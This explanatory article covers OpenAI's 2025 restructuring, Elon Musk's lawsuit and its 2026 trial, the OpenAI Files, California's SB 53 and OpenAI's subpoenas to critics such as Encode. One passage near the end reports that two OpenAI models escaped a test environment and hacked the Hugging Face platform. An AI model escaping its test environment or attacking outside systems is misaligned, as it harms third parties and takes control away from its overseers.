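# OpenAI's restructuring and its critics on X in 2025

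## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and Elon Musk's lawsuit over it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Throughout 2025, its leaders, former employees, outside nonprofits, two state attorneys general and its co-founder Elon Musk fought over how much power and money that charity would keep as OpenAI restructured to attract investors. The company's stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. People who fear that such a system could cause a catastrophe had a practical reason to care who controls the company, because a board with a duty to the public can halt a dangerous project at investors' expense, which a board that answers to investors may not want to do.

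### The charity and the company beneath it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk set up OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. It took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI, Inc. was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, quoted those words in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

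Research on the video game Dota persuaded OpenAI's founders that more computing power kept producing better results. The computing power they needed would cost billions of dollars a year, and donations soon looked too small to cover it. In March 2019 they announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI, L.P. According to the counterclaims OpenAI later filed against Musk, investors and employees got rights to a share of any future profits, but the subsidiary had to pursue the nonprofit's mission and the nonprofit's board controlled it (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year.

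Those rights came with a profit cap, which OpenAI set at 100 times the investment for its first investors. Someone who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. An ordinary success would never reach the cap. It was meant for the case in which OpenAI built AGI and earned more than any company had before, when most of the money would have belonged to the nonprofit.

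The board had real power over the business, but directors who used it risked losing their positions. In November 2023 the board fired Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats when he came back, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

By 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares. According to OpenAI, some had secured the right to take their money back with interest if the company failed to simplify its structure. The board planned to turn the capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That duty is weaker than a charity's. Shareholders own a PBC and take its profits, and under Delaware law only they can sue if the directors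 neglect the public purpose. Musk chose the same legal form when he founded his AI company, xAI, in 2023. Under OpenAI's plan, the nonprofit would swap its claim on future profits for shares in the PBC. The first version, which OpenAI dropped in May 2025, would also have ended the nonprofit's control. The version that took effect that October kept the nonprofit in control on new terms.

### Who can object when a charity changes course

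State attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf, since a charity has no owner to object if its directors let its assets go for too little. Delaware's attorney general has authority over the OpenAI nonprofit because the founders incorporated it there, and California's because it is registered in the state and has its headquarters in San Francisco. Either can go to court to stop directors from diverting charitable assets to another purpose or transferring them for less than they are worth. Few others can sue over such conduct. In cases of self-dealing by a charity's directors, California law lets the attorney general sue, along with the corporation itself, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorizes. Musk himself relied on this oversight. In a pretrial filing, OpenAI (2026) said he had told the court that the company had not received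 the two attorneys general's approvals and "may never obtain" them.

Encode, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, and a group of former OpenAI employees both tried to influence Musk's case through amicus briefs, which let people outside a lawsuit offer the court an argument. The judge is free to ignore these briefs. OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits became a separate dispute in 2025. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and in federal court a party's lawyers can usually send one to outsiders without first asking the judge. The recipient must comply, negotiate the scope or ask the court to cancel it.

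### Musk's claims and the March 2025 ruling

Musk gave the nonprofit $38 million in its first years, according to most trial reports, though the judge's 2025 order put the figure above $44 million. He left the board in February 2018. On February 29, 2024, he sued in San Francisco Superior Court, arguing that the certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange with Altman and a blog post together formed a binding "Founding Agreement". He withdrew the case that June, a day before a scheduled hearing, without giving a reason, ABC News reported in *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*.

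Musk sued again in August 2024, this time in federal court. By November the complaint had 26 claims, including fraud, racketeering and antitrust violations, with xAI as a co-plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant. The claim that lasted was breach of charitable trust. The law can treat someone who receives property for a stated charitable purpose as holding it in trust for that purpose. Musk said that Altman and Brockman had taken his money on those terms and then used it to build a business.

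At the end of November, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would freeze the restructuring until trial. Among other things, he also wanted the judge to stop OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding rivals. On March 4, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied all of these requests. She dealt briefly with the antitrust argument, for which xAI had offered mainly newspaper articles as evidence, and pointed out that xAI had raised over $11 billion despite the alleged boycott.

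Gonzalez Rogers took the charity claim more seriously. No contract or gift document set terms for Musk's donations, so the claim depended on emails. In one, from September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself. Gonzalez Rogers called his chance of winning a "toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction. She added that if a trust did exist, the remaining considerations would favor him, because using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a business does "significant and irreparable harm". Public money is involved because donors take tax deductions for their gifts.

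The parties also disputed whether Musk had standing, meaning the right to bring the claim at all. Under an older rule, a donor who creates a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it, but newer authorities, which California courts have followed, allow it. Gonzalez Rogers took the newer view and found Musk's standing sufficient for purposes of the motion, as a "settlor", the person whose property creates a trust. That finding depended on there being a trust. Without one, Musk would lose his basis for challenging the restructuring (Fortune, 2025).

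The judge offered an unusually fast trial on the charity claim, to be held in the fall of 2025, and put the other claims aside. Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, thought the ruling was better for Musk than the headlines suggested. He told NBC Bay Area (*Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big*, 2025) that the judge saw a possible "serious flaw" in the plan and wanted more evidence before acting on it.

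### The $97.4 billion bid and OpenAI's counterclaims

While that motion was pending, on February 10, 2025, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a $97.375 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets on behalf of xAI and a group of investors. The board unanimously rejected it four days later. Whatever Musk's motives, the offer arguably helped the nonprofit. If the nonprofit was going to trade its stake for shares, someone had to value the stake, and a public offer of nearly $100 billion would make a low valuation hard to defend.

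In counterclaims filed on April 9, OpenAI called the bid a sham meant to scare off investors and complicate the restructuring, and accused Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its business relationships. OpenAI noted that the letter came with no proof of financing and that none of the bidders had examined the business. One of them, the fund manager Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million and suggested on television that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. The company also alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel that Musk likes. These are allegations, and no court has ruled on whether the bid was genuine. Gonzalez Rogers did remark in a footnote to her March order that the offer undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm, since he was asking her to keep the assets inside the charity while trying to buy them.

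In August 2025 the judge let OpenAI's counterclaims go forward and permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims, two of them for racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

### The 2026 trial

The expedited trial was postponed to the spring. In an October motion to end the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing and that there was "no charitable trust for Musk to enforce". Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected the motion in January 2026. Musk then dropped two fraud claims and, because Gonzalez Rogers had voiced concern that he might use the trial to enrich himself, promised to seek no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controls, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI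 case* (2026). That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that the jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days of testimony and that Musk demanded $134 billion. Other outlets gave higher figures, such as the $150 billion in Tabios's (2026) *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and wanted Altman off the board. The founders had given the danger of AI as their reason for starting OpenAI, but the court allowed only limited discussion of it. Gonzalez Rogers would not let the AI safety researcher Stuart Russell, an expert witness, use the word "extinction" in front of the jury, ruling that it would be prejudicial.

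On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge was not bound by it, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims, which also ended the case against Microsoft. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form.

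That question concerned the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim, which here was three years. The period generally starts once the plaintiff knows of the wrong or has good reason to. Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024, so it was too late to sue over anything he knew or should have known about before August 2021. This hurt his case because OpenAI had announced the for-profit subsidiary in a public blog post in 2019 and, by its account, had told Musk beforehand and offered him equity, which he declined. Musk's complaint placed the decisive break much later, describing a conversion that was "now in full swing" in November 2024, but the jurors were not persuaded.

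### What the founders promised

The jury found that Musk sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Both sides have a reasonable argument on that question.

Musk's case begins with what the founders wrote. The certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" and disagreed with OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence its leaders had sought Musk's donations on those terms. Brockman testified that his stake is worth about $30 billion, and the jury saw journal notes in which he had wondered how to make a billion. Musk told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity," and his side would say that the charity's survival on paper hardly matters if its founders can get that rich from what it built.

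OpenAI responds that nobody promised it would remain purely nonprofit, and that Musk knew this better than most. In 2015 he told the other founders that the nonprofit structure was not "optimal". According to OpenAI, he agreed in 2017 that the lab needed a for-profit arm and demanded to run it, with a majority of the equity and control of the board. He had his wealth manager incorporate a public benefit corporation for the purpose. The other founders refused, and Sutskever warned him in an email against creating an "AGI dictatorship". Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. Another argument for the for-profit arm is that a charity living on donations could not have stayed in the race it was founded to influence, since training GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018.

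The 2017 negotiations are the most damaging evidence against Musk, because a donor who wanted a for-profit company that he controlled will struggle to show that he gave on the condition that there would never be one. They do much less damage to the public's claim, which rests on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and doesn't depend on Musk's emails. That claim belongs to the attorneys general and was not before this jury.

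After the verdict, Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality" and that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask her permission to appeal right away, since the trial had covered only three of Musk's claims and the rest of the suit was still open. By May 26, Musk's team was preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. It is unclear whether they have since filed the appeal.

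OpenAI's counterclaims were also still pending that August, when Musk formally answered them. He denied having been "incensed" when he left the board in 2018, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026), and pleaded "unclean hands", the defense that a court should not help a party that has itself engaged in misconduct.

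## The May 2025 reversal and the OpenAI Files

Musk was one of many people trying to stop a plan that OpenAI published on December 27, 2024. OpenAI (2024) wrote that its for-profit arm would become a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a value based on the work of independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. The plan would have made the nonprofit very rich but left it little say over how OpenAI built or released its models.

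OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Five years later major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at that scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI abandons plan to spin off for-profit arm* (2025) reported that the investors who could reclaim their money included those who had put in $6.6 billion in 2024 and given OpenAI two years to restructure. The Japanese technology group SoftBank could cut a planned $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not become an independent for-profit company by the end of 2025.

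Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags", The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a separate, well-funded charity would let the PBC become a "normal company", and argued that the mission also had to govern product decisions, including safety measures.

### The opposition in spring 2025

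California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was questioning OpenAI before it published the plan. On December 6 one of his deputies wrote to the company that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked what they were worth and how it planned to transfer them, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. OpenAI's critics spent the spring trying to persuade Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, to intervene.

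On April 9, about 60 nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders petitioned Bonta to take OpenAI to court and make it account for the charity's assets before it restructured. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led the group. The petitioners wanted the assets to go to charities independent of OpenAI. They pointed to nonprofit health providers in California that became businesses in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California, for example, gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock.

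Two days later, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file an amicus brief in Musk's case. They argued that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, it would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied the request. In a footnote that TFD's *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reproduces, she wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues then before her.

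Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) made the most detailed legal case against the plan. Its organizers sent it to both attorneys general on April 17 and made it public the following week. The more than 30 signatories included three Nobel laureates (the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz), professors of corporate law, staff from Encode and a group of former OpenAI employees.

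The petitioners in California were mostly concerned with the charity's money, but the signers of this letter argued that no sum could make up for losing control of the company. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and they reasoned that controlling a leading AI company serves that purpose better than any amount of grantmaking could. They cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court held that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals". They asked the attorneys general to imagine a nonprofit founded to keep nuclear technology safe selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

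The signers listed six safeguards that the plan would remove or put in doubt, including the profit cap. Another was a promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did, and to help it instead. The signers also quoted Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress that the company's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission, and asked what had changed since.

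OpenAI argued that a lab without capital falls behind and cannot shape how AGI turns out. The signers replied that keeping up helps humanity only if OpenAI is a better steward than its rivals, and that its legal duty to the public was the main reason to think so. They also pointed out that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the profit cap, but not why simplifying its shares required the nonprofit to give up control. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said it would simplify its shares and leave the nonprofit in control.

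### What changed on May 5

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a revised plan, with a note from its board chair, Bret Taylor, and a letter from Altman to employees. It had four main points, which the company also posted on X:

- The nonprofit would continue to control OpenAI.
- The for-profit arm would become a PBC.
- The nonprofit would control the PBC and own a large share of it.
- The nonprofit and the PBC would have the same mission.

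Of the four points, only the nonprofit's control reversed the December plan, which had already included the PBC, the nonprofit's shares and the common mission. The profit cap was not among the four points, but Altman covered it in his letter. He wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies, so everyone would now get ordinary stock. That reasoning is open to question, because if competition makes enormous returns unlikely, such a high cap costs investors little and there is less need to remove it.

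| | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board manages it | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints and can remove |
| Directors' duty | Mission comes before profit | Balance the mission with shareholders' interests | Balance the mission with shareholders' interests |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares, with no word on the cap | Ordinary shares, no cap |
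| Nonprofit's financial claim | Profits above the cap | Shares in the PBC | Shares in the PBC |

Taylor told reporters that the PBC's first directors would probably be the nonprofit's board members, but he would not say how big the nonprofit's stake would be (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Altman conceded that raising money might be easier for "a fully normal company" but said the new structure was good enough.

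Musk's lawyer called the announcement a transparent dodge that left the core issue unresolved. Musk himself had posted nothing about it on X by the next morning, according to *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions* (Oreskovic, 2025). The San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* reported that Fred Blackwell, the foundation's head, still wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to an independent public trust. SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed", as quoted in the newsletter Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

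Some of the people who wrote the April letter sent the attorneys general another that month, Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025). The *Update* said that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that voting control would give the nonprofit less power than it seemed to. A PBC's directors must weigh profit against the mission, whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit fired a board for putting profit first, the replacements would have the same legal duty and might have to make the same choice. The *Update* proposed writing into the PBC's certificate of incorporation that the mission comes first.

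### OpenAI's defense, and why it changed course

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the April 9 petition on May 15 with *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They told Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and that it could also veto a sale of the company or a change to its mission. Press reports had left it unclear whether the nonprofit could fire directors. Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain letters, told Obsolete that he was glad to learn of this power, but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit already had.

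The lawyers denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets. They said that the nonprofit's assets were mostly its stake in the capped-profit company, that it had acquired part of that stake in 2019 in exchange for independently valued assets, and that it still held the stake. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser. They also said that many potential investors had declined to invest in OpenAI because of its structure.

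Other parts of the letter were less persuasive. The lawyers said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work, but the petitioners had made that claim on April 9, when it fairly described OpenAI's published plan. The lawyers also said that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors" and attacked Musk at length, though the petitioners were California charities and labor leaders. The lawyers' own account of the directors' duties supports the critics. They quoted the existing company's terms, which put the duty to the mission ahead of profit, then wrote that Delaware law would require the PBC's directors to balance the mission against other interests, including shareholders'.

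Musk's lawyer was wrong to treat the change as meaningless, because the May plan let the nonprofit keep the power to choose who runs OpenAI, which it would have lost under the December plan. Since the nonprofit can dismiss directors at will, they have good reason to favor the mission when the law lets them balance it against other interests. But the critics were right that investors got what they most wanted.

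Altman and Taylor credited the reversal to civic leaders and discussions with the two attorneys general. Altman apparently told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with it, and Oreskovic responded, "Sure." Both explanations suited OpenAI, which still needed the attorneys general not to block the new plan and was suing Musk.

The attorneys general are still the best-supported explanation. Either could sue, and Bonta's office had been investigating for months. In October, after the recapitalization closed, Taylor again wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made "several changes as a result of those discussions". Bonta's office was not following Musk's lead. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office had declined to join in April, saying it did not see how the suit served the public interest.

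Even so, the lawsuit probably mattered more than Altman suggested. The week before the announcement, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had let some of Musk's claims go to trial. If the board had stuck to the December plan, it would have had to defend the nonprofit's loss of control before a judge who had already written about the harm such a conversion could do. SoftBank's reaction suggests that keeping the nonprofit in control bothered investors less than OpenAI had feared, which may have been another reason for the reversal. How much each factor influenced the board is a matter of inference.

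### The OpenAI Files

On June 18, 2025, two watchdog nonprofits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), an online collection of documented complaints about the company. They drew on more than 200 sources, according to Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). These included legal complaints, news stories, open letters and social media posts. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material was already public. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called the collection "an archival project" in an interview for The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. Its claims are therefore only as reliable as their sources, which vary a lot across its four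 areas of concern: restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

The OpenAI Files has its strongest evidence in the section on restructuring, because that section quotes OpenAI itself. It compares OpenAI's 2019 promise to put the mission ahead of investors' returns with the December 2024 plan to balance the two. Altman himself had confirmed the end of the profit cap.

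The best-documented transparency issue is the exit agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Vox reported in May 2024 that it barred them from criticizing the company for life, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped those terms after the story came out. Also in May 2024, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

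The evidence about Altman's integrity was mostly secondhand in 2025. The Files quoted remarks that Karen Hao had reported in The Atlantic, including Ilya Sutskever's comment that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Better evidence came out at the 2026 trial. Former directors testified that the board had removed Altman over a pattern of behavior involving his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was completely trustworthy.

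The two groups wanted OpenAI to keep the profit cap, guarantee that its mission came first and accept stronger oversight, including careful vetting of its leaders for conflicts of interest. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune. The groups said they had taken no money or help from Musk or any other OpenAI competitor. OpenAI's lawyers soon subpoenaed the Midas Project to investigate that statement.

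### Altman's stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI

The fourth area, conflicts of interest, looked more speculative in 2025. The Files pointed to Altman's investments and to directors whose outside interests might influence their view of the restructuring, but the size of Altman's holdings was not public. In May 2026 Musk's lawyers showed the jury a list of his holdings in nine companies. At the end of 2025 Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The list included $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-aging drugs. Altman owned no direct stake in OpenAI.

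A large holding does not by itself show a serious conflict of interest. Stripe has so many customers that one more contract would barely change its value. Altman's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, but OpenAI had agreed to a $10 billion computing deal with it.

Altman's stake in Helion is harder to dismiss because the company has no revenue, so its value depends on what investors and future customers think of its prospects. A commitment from OpenAI could change that considerably. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed an agreement in 2024. He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, according to press reports that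 the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited in a letter to him. At that price, his $1.7 billion stake would have been worth about $10 billion on paper.

Altman's defense is that he followed normal procedure. When OpenAI negotiated a content deal with Reddit, in which he then held a large stake, he had other people in the room and left the final terms to the board. He called this a "standard corporate recusal". Recusal keeps an executive out of the final decision but does less to limit his influence on which companies are considered, and with Helion, Altman raised the idea himself. Recusal also depends on colleagues who are free to say no. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed at the trial that he held stakes in two startups that Altman had backed and a share of Altman's family fund.

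The court document supports the claim in the OpenAI Files that Altman had large potential conflicts of interest. It does not show that OpenAI overpaid anyone or that Altman broke the company's rules. The House committee asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, and ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the matter before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The jury did not rule on the matter.

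### The August 2025 open letter

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's critics did not know the terms of the new plan. On August 4 the Not For Private Gain letter's lead authors published an open letter at openai-transparency.org with the Midas Project and the California coalition behind the April petition. More than 100 people and organizations signed, according to Encode (2025). Among them were Hinton, Lessig, the actor Stephen Fry, nine former OpenAI staff and the former director Helen Toner.

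They asked OpenAI seven questions, including whether it would still have a legal duty to put its mission ahead of profit, how much authority the nonprofit would keep, and whether the nonprofit's directors stood to gain financially from the restructuring. The other questions were about the profit cap, the commercial use of AGI, the promises in the Charter, and the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the company it controlled. OpenAI had not published that agreement, so outsiders could not compare the nonprofit's existing powers with those it would have under the new plan.

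In May, OpenAI had in effect answered the question about the cap. On September 11, Taylor (2025) repeated in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would control the PBC and disclosed that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. OpenAI was still negotiating with the attorneys general over the wording of the directors' duties, which the critics cared about most.

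## The subpoenas to critics and Nathan Calvin's thread on X

While OpenAI was negotiating with the attorneys general in August 2025, its lawyers in the Musk case subpoenaed nonprofits that were campaigning against the restructuring. One was Encode, a group with three full-time employees that Sneha Revanur had founded in 2020, when she was 15.

Encode had opposed OpenAI twice. While Judge Gonzalez Rogers was considering Musk's request for an injunction, Encode filed an amicus brief arguing that halting the restructuring would serve the public interest. It was also one of three sponsors of SB 53, a California bill on AI safety, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*.

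### SB 53 and OpenAI's letter to the governor

On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which applies to developers of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Developers generally must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The law also protects employees who report dangers and lets the attorney general's office seek civil penalties (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading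 artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

Seven weeks before the signing, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed a similar framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already committed to testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so under its own proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything more.

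Lehane argued that federal agencies can run tests that a state cannot, because the tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors. The point about duplication has some merit, since the European code covers much of the same ground. But he asked California to accept either the code or a voluntary agreement with a federal agency, so the agreement alone would have been enough, even if it did not require the company to publish anything.

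The lobbying was not secret, since OpenAI (2025) posted the letter on its website the next day. In *OpenAI #14*, the blogger thezvi called it a "deeply bad faith letter" opposing the bill. OpenAI maintains that it never opposed SB 53 and only offered comments on how to fit it together with other standards. Lehane did not ask for a veto, but if Newsom had agreed to his request, the law would have had little effect on OpenAI.

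A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law that would require developers to tighten their security and monitor models for dangerous behavior during training and testing. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the rules might be needed anyway.

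### How the subpoenas became public

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode that August, while the legislature was still debating SB 53. One was addressed to the organization and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, broke the story in September. Its article made the demands sound fairly narrow, as if OpenAI mainly wanted Encode's communications with Musk and Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such communications existed. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company was trying to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

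Calvin kept quiet about the rest until Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he hadn't wanted SB 53 to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting. On October 10 he published a thread on X. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces it along with many of the replies. Calvin wrote that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He believed the company was using its fight with Musk as an excuse to "intimidate their critics" and to suggest that Musk was directing every one of them. Musk did not fund Encode, Calvin wrote, and had never spoken to anyone there. He conceded that if OpenAI had asked Encode only about its funders and its contacts with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith".

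Calvin also accused OpenAI of trying to gut SB 53 through the letter to Newsom, and said he had laughed out loud when Lehane later claimed that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. But he also said that he used OpenAI's products and that some of its safety research deserved "genuine praise".

Goldman and Krietzberg called the thread viral. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied the same day, and national news organizations were covering the dispute within a week.

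### The nine requests

Kwon posted the list of documents OpenAI had demanded and invited people to judge for themselves. Two of the requests name the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Limit on the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on how Encode was formed | Musk's involvement |
| 2 | Documents on Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Involvement by Musk, FLI, Meta or Zuckerberg |
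| 3 | Communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Those with Musk, FLI, Meta or Zuckerberg |
| 4 | Documents on gifts, loans or investments | Musk's money |
| 5 | The name of every funder, with amounts and dates | None |
| 6 | Documents on OpenAI's governance and any change to it | None |
| 7 | Documents on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | None |
| 8 | Documents on the August open letter to OpenAI | Musk's involvement |
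| 9 | Documents on any bid for OpenAI or its assets | Any bidder |

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk. Its pending counterclaims accuse him of a long harassment campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025). Secret payments from Musk to nonprofits to attack the company would have been useful evidence. Requests 1 to 4 and request 8 mostly fit that purpose, and thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI, did not fault the company for request 4.

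Requests 5, 6 and 7 are much harder to justify on those grounds. In request 7, OpenAI asked for all documents about SB 53, "including" any that showed coordination with Musk. Asking for all of them, rather than just the Musk documents, added only documents unrelated to him, such as Calvin's messages to legislators about the bill. Request 6 was also too broad. Encode had spent months campaigning on OpenAI's governance, so the request covered much of Encode's correspondence, including any with OpenAI employees who had raised concerns in confidence.

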